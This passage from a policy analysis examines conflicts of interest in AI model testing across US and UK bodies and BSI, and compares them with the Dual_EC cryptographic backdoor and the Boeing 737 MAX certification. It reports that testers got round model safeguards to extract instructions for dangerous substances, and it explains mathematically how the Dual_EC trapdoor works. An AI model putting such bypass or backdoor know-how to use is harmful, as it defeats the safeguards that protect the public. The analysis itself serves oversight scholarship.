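About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

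There is a case for secrecy in this field, because a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker. But the instruction covered the centre's public reports in general, and the centre could publish scores without the methods that would help an attacker. Budd's letter of 26 June asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

The instruction also shows the difference between independence from the tested companies and independence from the government. Government officials stopped the publication, citing national security. The halt seems unlikely to have been a favour to the companies, at least to all of them, since OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only a week before. The companies still benefit, because nobody outside can now learn whether one of their models did badly.

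*Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason.

### A review framework that only companies have seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework "with AI developers". On 4 August, the White House briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials said they had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling".

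There is little evidence that the companies wrote their own rules in private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details of the framework hours before the briefing. However, the framework was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way, which those companies knew well.

What is known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The government keeps it in a high-security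 environment and logs access, and the company's staff may have limited use of it. A mix of officials, rather than one agency, runs the review, so the centre's role is uncertain.

An undefined threshold, like a vague clause in a standard, favours companies that have discussed it with the people who apply it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Smaller developers, some of whom release such models, told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed products that appear to have government approval. If they did, the review would work much like CESI's whitelist.

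Critics disagree about what is wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw a licensing system taking shape in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wanted enforceable rules and argued that a rulebook known only to companies can't protect the public. On 9 September it published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could question it. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated the same day as Trump's order, has a section on the centre and a part on independent verification.

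### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described its four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports.

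| Company | In the consortium at its start | Testing agreement by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | None announced | Yes |

The outside auditor is the accord's most useful addition, since the centre tests models and has no general duty to check whether a company's own safety controls work. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. If auditors apply those standards, they will be judging the companies by criteria the companies wrote together, without a public agency, a university or a consumer organisation taking part. The accord is two pages long, which leaves little room to settle who chooses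 and pays the auditor. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Auditors' early habits may therefore matter beyond the accord, because a legislator looking for an existing audit rule would find the companies' version first.

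In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry the work forward (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

Clayton knows the model from finance, since he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers fund a self-regulatory body called FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines them and fines those who break the rules. This is tolerable largely because the SEC supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. An AI version would let the industry both set the standards and judge compliance with them unless it had a similar supervisor, in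 which case it might be stricter than the present arrangement, under which no one has to take any test. Clayton has not said publicly whether it would have one, and CAISI would be the obvious candidate only if it had far more staff and legal power.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that White House officials had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal reporting line is hard to verify from outside, and hard to challenge because there is no document to object to.

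The report described a centre with little means of resisting pressure. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Fall, his successor, left in July, and NIST's head has since doubled as acting director. Because he also runs NIST, he has less time to dispute an instruction than a permanent director would. A permanent director with a fixed term and a public reputation could also refuse an instruction and resign over it.

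Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make the policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermined trust in its oversight of AI. A White House could also press a testing centre to favour a friendly developer or to treat one it is fighting with harshly. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

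Others argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because independence does little good if companies can ignore the centre, and the June export order suggests that it takes a cabinet secretary to make a developer withdraw a model. A tester with access to the White House might get officials to act on a dangerous result within a day. In principle, the centre could have that access and stay independent if its staff settled their findings before any official saw them and published them on a fixed schedule.

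The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where one federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and writes national standards. That agency has a double role too, but carmakers, insurers and buyers can examine and dispute its results. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and by November it still had not resumed.

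## United Kingdom: AISI's voluntary testing and BSI's two roles

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same American models as CAISSI, has about eight times the budget, and still publishes findings. It has no legal right to see a model before release, so it depends on developers to provide access. In October 2026 it announced that it would also work with those developers on best practice for the industry. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has a more traditional double role, since it is the national standards body and companies in its group sell certification, including for AI.

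### Tests that lead to no certificate

AISI, now the AI Security Institute, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. That month, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. AISI is a directorate of a government department, not a separate public body. By its own count, it studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems in its first two years.

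The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains that AISI does not treat its evaluations as certificates because it thought the science too new for anyone to give confident assurance that a system is safe. This protects AISI somewhat from pressure, because developers have less reason to push for a good result when they cannot win a certificate. But developers can still mention in their release notes that AISI tested a model, and customers may read that as approval.

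Two of the reasons AISI gave for outside evaluation can conflict. Outside evaluators can check companies' claims, and people often trust them because they have no conflict of interest. They can also act as a "constructive partner" to developers and help improve their safeguards. Suppose AISI's testers find a way to get weapons advice out of a model, the company writes a filter, and the testers suggest how to strengthen it. When they test the final version, they are partly judging their own advice, which is a self-review threat even though nobody has written a standard. The public is still better off with the stronger filter, and AISI could reduce the threat by giving the last test to staff who had no part in the repairs.

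The 2024 document also describes three levels of testing, which AISI was trying out:

| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests in many areas | 1–2 weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Try to draw out hidden abilities by hand, devise new attacks, bring in some experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Run full expert attacks on the model and sometimes studies with human users | Several weeks |

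A worrying result at one level of testing is meant to trigger the next. But the developer decides when to hand over the model, and so how far the testers can get before launch. If AISI receives a model ten days before release, it can complete the light tests and perhaps some of the standard ones, but not the most thorough ones, even though the company has not interfered with any test.

### Agreements, money and staff

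Companies work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) under voluntary agreements. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it has since expanded. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen the safeguards on their models. The developers gave the testers deep access to their systems. An evaluator who can see how a filter works will find more flaws than one who can only send prompts, and a law could not easily force a company to give that much help.

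The government also signs broader agreements with the same companies. On 14 February 2025, the day it gave AISI its present name, it announced a memorandum with Anthropic that covered the use of AI in public services. So ministers want Anthropic's investment and products while their own institute tests its models. Much less is public about the terms of individual tests, such as how long a company may delay publication of a finding, than about these agreements.

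Companies help fund AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among its backers when it started in July 2025, and OpenAI later pledged more than £5 million. AISI announced the first 60 projects in February 2026. The money goes to researchers rather than to AISI's testers and is small beside AISI's own budget, so it gives AISI little reason to go easy on OpenAI. But AISI would lose a partner in a programme it values if its relationship with OpenAI broke down. AISI could publish each company's contribution next to its findings on that company's models.

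Staff also connect AISI to the companies. Its early technical recruits included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI needs them because few people outside the companies know how to test such models, and they accept lower pay than the companies offer. But they may have friends at their old employers or hope to return. Civil service rules require staff to declare their interests and allow departments to set conditions on jobs they take after leaving. A published count of moves between AISI and the companies, in each direction, would help outsiders judge how much those rules matter.

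The best-known recent dispute about such a move involved Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who was outside AISI. He took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter of 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government thought some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The same question applies to an AISI tester with a job offer from a developer. A single tester can step aside from a test, but an institute with a dozen former OpenAI staff would lose much of its expertise if it kept them all away from OpenAI's models.

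### Seventeen days without access

AISI's testing was voluntary, and in 2024 MPs reported that it had been unable to get some developers' models before release. They wanted the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). Cooperation then improved, and in May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic before it released Mythos (Westminster Brief).

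AISI's access to models does not give it a say in their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. A developer may repair a flaw between the test and the launch, so the finding alone does not prove the release was wrong. But no public body in Britain had the power to decide whether any repair was good enough.

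On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

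*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. That is longer than AISI allowed for either of its first two levels of testing. If a company had released a model in that period, AISI might not have been able to start testing it until the public had access.

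The pressure came from a foreign government, not from the companies AISI tests, and AISI's good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't prevent the interruption. AISI's dependence on companies for access was already a worry, and it now also has a reason to avoid findings that would annoy Washington. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason. The risk is also hard to separate from ordinary diplomatic caution, since AISI is part of a government that has other business with the United States.

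### Best practice that could become a standard

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a plan for work with developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, especially because some risks now appear during development, before release, and it set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent. The plan followed the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

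The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that it would work with developers and others to establish best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards". It drew on its experience of testing models with industry and other technical authorities, including CAISSI. It was "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers can ignore the result. In an earlier account of its first year, AISI had listed developing global standards with governments and AI companies as one of its three main lines of work.

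There is a good case for AISI's involvement because it has studied systems from competing companies and can notice when several share a weakness, which no company could tell from its own systems alone.

The plan could gradually create a self-review threat. Suppose AISI proposes that developers cut off experimental AI agents from the internet during training. A company explains that its training needs some web access, and AISI accepts "monitored access" instead. Two years later, a standards committee copies the phrase into a formal standard. By then, AISI may be reporting on how well developers contain their agents. If the monitoring proves inadequate, its testers will have to say that a practice their own institute agreed to was too weak, and they will have to say this about companies whose goodwill they need. AISI could publish a record of such drafting concessions without revealing trade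 secrets.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, to become the established standard for public bodies, testing firms and developers. They also want AISI to help set the requirements for British firms that evaluate models used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks testing and certifying bodies, would certify the firms that meet them. This would usefully separate writing the requirements from judging the firms. They admit that their proposals would take AISI beyond its present remit and require a political decision.

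Evaluators usually trust a result more when a second laboratory repeats the test and gets the same answer. But if both laboratories use Inspect with the same built-in tests, a mistake in the scoring code will produce the same wrong answer twice. Anyone can read the code and report mistakes, which reduces this risk, but independent laboratories should sometimes use different software.

### The network's guidance for evaluators

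AISI also writes guidance with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are likely to start with automated tests before attempting anything harder.

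The advice would prevent some of the problems that vague standards cause. Evaluators should state what they want to measure before they start. If they later change the prompts or the grading instructions, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. When another AI model does the grading, they should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgments. The network also warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

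The network kept the document's scope narrow, leaving out attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, guidance on building new tests, and the interpretation of results, in which someone turns a score into a verdict. None of the document's three parts addresses the evaluator's independence from the developer. It does advise evaluators who test for a private firm to consider the client's business objectives. A firm that screens job applicants, for instance, may care more about missing good candidates than about letting weak ones through. This advice is sensible when the client is buying the system, but it lets a developer that hires the evaluator help choose how its own system is measured.

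According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), industry leaders and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting that coincided with the document's completion. Their presence does not show that they shaped the text. Canada's institute argued in a companion piece that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, and withhold only details that could help an attacker or spoil the test.

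### Parliament asks for legal powers

The House of Commons took up AISI's dependence on goodwill that autumn. The committee that oversees the business and science department had tried to meet AISI in July. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer and had then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament is one of the few outside bodies that can ask AISI whether it has gone easy on a company, so slow answers weaken that check.

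AISI gave evidence on 13 October, appearing last, alongside senior officials. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, about why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they work with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

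The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee praised AISI's work but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. The second is the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and the third is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

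The committee also wanted ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would change AISI's role as well as the companies'. In 2024 AISI had begun identifying thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and planned to define in advance which test results would cross them. An institute that sets the threshold, runs the test and announces the result faces a self-review threat even if no company is involved. If ministers set the threshold after hearing AISI's advice, AISI can report that a model crosses it without having to defend the threshold itself.

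Independent verifiers would need criteria to apply. The obvious source is the best practice that AISI is developing with the companies, and using it would put the verifiers in much the same position as the White House accord's auditors.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, which gives it until mid-January 2027. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke of making the companies' agreements legally binding and turning AISI into an arm's-length body. Ministers' answers in 2025 were more cautious. When an MP asked in July about statutory powers for AISI, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In October, another minister gave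 much the same answer to a question in the Lords about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament).

The main argument against giving AISI legal powers is that they could make the companies less helpful. At present a developer's engineers may show AISI an unfinished model, explain a weak filter or switch off a safeguard, because they expect help in return. If AISI could use what it learned to block a launch, the company's lawyers would probably decide what the engineers could say. AISI might then be guaranteed a copy of the finished model but lose the engineers' voluntary help. A company could also launch in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and British law applies to them only when they do business in Britain.

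This is a serious argument, but much of it depends on who holds the powers. Parliament could give a separate regulator the right to demand access and stop a release, and leave AISI to run tests and give advice. Engineers might then be nearly as frank with AISI as they are now, if the law limited what AISI had to pass on. The September episode also weakens the claim that goodwill is the safer basis, since the companies' willingness to cooperate did not ensure that AISI kept receiving models. A British law might not have done so either, because Anthropic could have avoided choosing between a White House request and a British legal duty by postponing its British launch. But a law that required testing before release would at least have prevented companies from releasing untested models in Britain.

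### BSI's two businesses

BSI, founded in 1901, has both written standards and licensed product marks for most of its history. Its 1929 royal charter allows it to prepare British Standards and to license marks showing that goods meet them, the best known being the Kitemark. It has no shareholders. The government recognises it as the national standards body in a memorandum of understanding. In the May 2026 Commons exchange about AI, a minister called Britain lucky to have the oldest standards institute in the world.

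Separate companies in the group handle different parts of the work:

| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| The British Standards Institution | National standards body |
| BSI Standards Limited | Publishes and sells the standards |
| BSI Assurance UK Ltd | Certifies management systems and products; approved body under UK product law |
| BSI Group The Netherlands B.V. | EU notified body, mainly known for medical devices |

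The committees that write British Standards consist mostly of outside volunteers, and BSI staff run the process. UKAS accredits BSI's certification business in Britain, and Dutch authorities supervise its notified body in Amsterdam. These arrangements make it hard for a BSI salesperson to order a change in a standard, but they don't remove BSI's financial interest in the standards.

The group's revenue is well over £500 million a year, most of it from certification, testing and related services, and a much smaller share from standards. Standards bring in less because a customer typically pays a few hundred pounds once for a copy, while certification of a management system normally runs on a three-year cycle with annual audits, and many customers then renew it.

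This gives BSI an interest in whether a committee writes a standard as guidance on what companies should do or as requirements they must meet to conform. Auditors can certify a company only against requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that divided JTC 21, contains requirements and has created a market for certificates, whereas ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, is guidance and has not. BSI publishes the British editions of both and sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Requirements also benefit the public, because an outsider can check whether a company has met them, so a certifier's preference for them is not in itself a sign of bias.

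BSI had only limited control over ISO/IEC 42001, because many countries' standards bodies took part and BSI had one vote. Rival certifiers sell certificates for the same standard, so BSI shares the gain from a larger market with them. The self-review threat is therefore much weaker than at CESI. It would be stronger for a standard that BSI develops itself, such as BS 30440, its 2023 specification for validating AI used in healthcare. If BSI's auditors certified products against that text, they would find it awkward to report that it missed an important risk.

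Like all commercial certifiers, BSI also faces a self-interest threat, because a company that fails a BSI audit can hire a rival and stop paying the annual fees. UKAS is the main check on this.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for managing its AI, such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, but not that the AI itself has been tested. A company could hold one and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Because the certificate carries the name of the national standards body, some buyers may mistake it for official British approval of the product, which would increase BSI's income.

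### BSI in Brussels

BSI could also combine its two roles in the European Union. Although Britain has left the EU, BSI remains a member of CEN and CENELEC. Its AI committee forms the British position on the EU's AI standards, and BSI casts the vote. Its Dutch company could certify systems against those standards once it has been designated under the AI Act. The Act's independence rules concern a certifier's ties to the makers of AI systems, so a sister company's part in the vote is unlikely to disqualify the Dutch company.

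In early 2026 BSI published a paper on the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act. BSI (2026) described itself as a global provider of independent testing and certification, and did not mention anywhere in the paper that it is also Britain's national standards body. Several of its requests would help notified bodies, and some of those would also help patients. The proposal would have stopped notified bodies from reviewing or testing the datasets behind AI in products such as medical devices, and BSI asked for this power to be restored. If a tumour-detection program had been trained almost entirely on scans of men, a certifier who could not see the data might miss the fault. This medical argument is sound, although restoring the power would also give certifiers more work to charge for.

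BSI also wanted authorities to treat AI Act designation as an extension of a certifier's existing approval and to focus on the certifier's AI skills. It reasoned that authorities had already checked the independence and impartiality of established notified bodies under similar rules. That would save time, but the earlier checks concerned a different industry. A certifier with no ties to heart valve makers may have new ties to AI developers, which an authority would find only by checking again.

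BSI's third request was for the high-risk rules to start on fixed dates. The Commission had proposed linking their start to the availability of harmonised standards. BSI opposed this because the standards are voluntary and nobody could say when they would be ready. It also argued that delay would leave the public without protection and discourage certifiers from investing. The group's two businesses had different interests here. If the rules took effect before the Commission had cited any standard, every maker of a biometric system would have to use a notified body. So if the standards, which BSI's committee helps to write, were late, certifiers could gain customers, including BSI's Dutch company if it took on biometric work.

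The paper does not show that BSI wanted the standards to be late, and its detailed arguments mostly concern medical devices, which usually need a notified body anyway. The final law set fixed dates, as BSI had wanted, but this is weak evidence of influence because many others also wanted certainty. The law kept the 18-month limit on certifiers working without full AI Act designation, although BSI had asked for more flexibility. It also left the Commission to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models, although BSI had wanted notified bodies to do this.

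## What happened in cryptography, aviation, medical devices and pollution audits

Public evidence about AI so far mostly documents conflicts of interest, and there is little to show whether they changed any verdicts. The evidence is better in four older cases. A US standards agency adopted a cryptographic method from an intelligence agency that had a reason to weaken it. Boeing employees helped to certify a Boeing aircraft model that later had two crashes. A German certifier approved the quality system of a company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial of a new way to choose and pay pollution auditors. Only the cryptography case is mainly about drafting a standard, so the other three are less direct evidence about joint drafting.

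### Cryptography: a generator from the NSA

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers. Many computers use a generator that turns a short unpredictable value into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys and read the messages.

In 2006 NIST recommended four random number generators for government use. It wrote the recommendation with the NSA, which supplied one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA protects government communications, but it also intercepts and decodes other people's, and a flaw in the generator that only the NSA knew about would have made the decoding easier.

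Dual_EC uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number s and does two calculations, where x(·) means the first coordinate of a point:

$$\text{output} = x(sQ)\ \text{without its first 16 bits}, \qquad \text{next } s = x(sP)$$

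Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits to recover the point sQ, and then multiply it by d:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so the eavesdropper can compute every later output. Doing this requires d, and nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether anyone has it.

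Outside researchers pointed out in 2005, during drafting, that the generator could contain a trapdoor. In 2006 others showed that its output was slightly biased, which violated NIST's own requirements. Discarding more bits of each output would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical, since each additional discarded bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker has to make. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

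NIST added an optional method for choosing new points in a way that proves nobody knows the secret value d. But NIST's own validation programme for cryptographic products required those with Dual_EC to include the NSA's original points. More than 50 validated products contained the generator. NIST's testing programme therefore reinforced the mistake in its standard by requiring the points that outsiders had warned the drafters about.

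In September 2013 newspapers published documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that described an NSA programme to influence standards and weaken commercial encryption. Within days NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC, a random number generator, and it later removed it from its recommendations.

### The 2014 review and the rules that followed

NIST's director asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. Their report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes separate assessments by experts from Google, Microsoft, Visa, the standards body ANSI and three universities. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA when it should have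 used its own judgment.

Felten reports that someone at NIST said the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. Accountants similarly treat a conflict of interest as a problem before anyone has proved bias. Felten adds that even if NIST had known the NSA was innocent, keeping the NSA's points would have been a mistake, because the suspicion alone discouraged people from using the standard.

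Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gave an insider's explanation. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, listed four causes:

- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked.
- The small group editing the text ignored or played down criticism from outside.
- Dual_EC had a champion in the group, and members wanted products already in use to comply.
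- NIST kept poor records, so its staff later struggled to find old drafts, notes and minutes.

None of these required anyone at NIST to be dishonest. Readers of the published text could not tell how far the NSA had been involved, because NIST had put its NSA co-authors in the acknowledgements instead of listing them as authors. NIST released much of the drafting record, including emails and committee notes, only in 2014.

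The advisers urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. Felten also objected to a 1989 agreement between the two agencies that let either one refer a disputed text to cabinet level and barred any action until the dispute was resolved. A 2010 version of the agreement had already dropped that clause.

After two public drafts, NIST (2016) adopted new rules for writing its cryptographic standards. NIST must now publicly credit every contribution that significantly affects a text, and name the agency behind any algorithm that government staff designed. It must post and answer comments on its drafts, and explain each substantive change. It also committed to managing conflicts of interest, keeping enough in-house expertise to make independent decisions, and reviewing the rules every five years.

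Even under these rules, the law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. Some NSA employees' names are secret, so NIST may be able to credit only the agency. Kelsey told cryptographers in 2015 that the procedural changes might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC. He had more confidence in independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

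AI evaluators may depend on developers' expertise as NIST depended on the NSA's, although an AI company can't hide a secret number in a pass mark. Outsiders would probably find it harder to show that an AI standard is flawed. Cryptographers could prove from the published text that a trapdoor was possible, but critics of an AI standard can rarely offer such definite evidence that a pass mark is too low or a risk is missing. Even with the cryptographers' proof, it took a leak of secret documents to get the standard withdrawn.

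### Twenty-six years of doubt about an innocent choice

NIST's elliptic curves have a similar history but a better outcome. NIST published them in 2000 for digital signatures, and they became some of the most widely used curves in the world. The NSA generated each curve by passing a starting value, or seed, through a one-way function. Anyone could check that the seed produced the curve, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

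If the NSA had secretly known that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that it couldn't say how many seeds the NSA had tried. Felten suggested generating new curves in public.

The best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had forgotten the exact words. People spent years searching for the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number function, started from the computer's clock (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

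Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed this by rewriting the program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). He showed, for example, that the seed of the popular P-256 curve was the 1,842nd candidate after a start on 16 August 1997. About half of the program's valid seeds never became published curves, and nobody knows why. Even so, the finding leaves the NSA very little room to have cheated. If the NSA could have started the program at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then picked any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. An attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have needed 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many.

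The curves were probably sound, as most specialists had thought. But Valsorda says the speculation damaged confidence in good cryptography, and he and others spent time and money on a question that a note written in 1997 could have answered. The people involved could not reconstruct the note from memory, since the story about the joke was wrong.

An AI standards committee that agrees on a 90% pass mark without recording why invites the same doubts. They may be harder to remove, because no calculation can recover the committee's reasons, whereas a computer could settle the doubts about the seeds by reproducing them exactly.

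### Aviation: Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50. Boeing paid the unit's members, but they had to represent the FAA's interests when they approved a design.

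The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. It found that Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Federal guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would react within four seconds to a fault such as MCAS activating by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

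The committee also had rare evidence of pressure on the assessors. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid delay and extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

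In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept the system of delegating certification work to units within manufacturers but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for its unit and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. The FAA may not delegate decisions on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

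The changes have not removed the problem. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their pay and layoff ranking.

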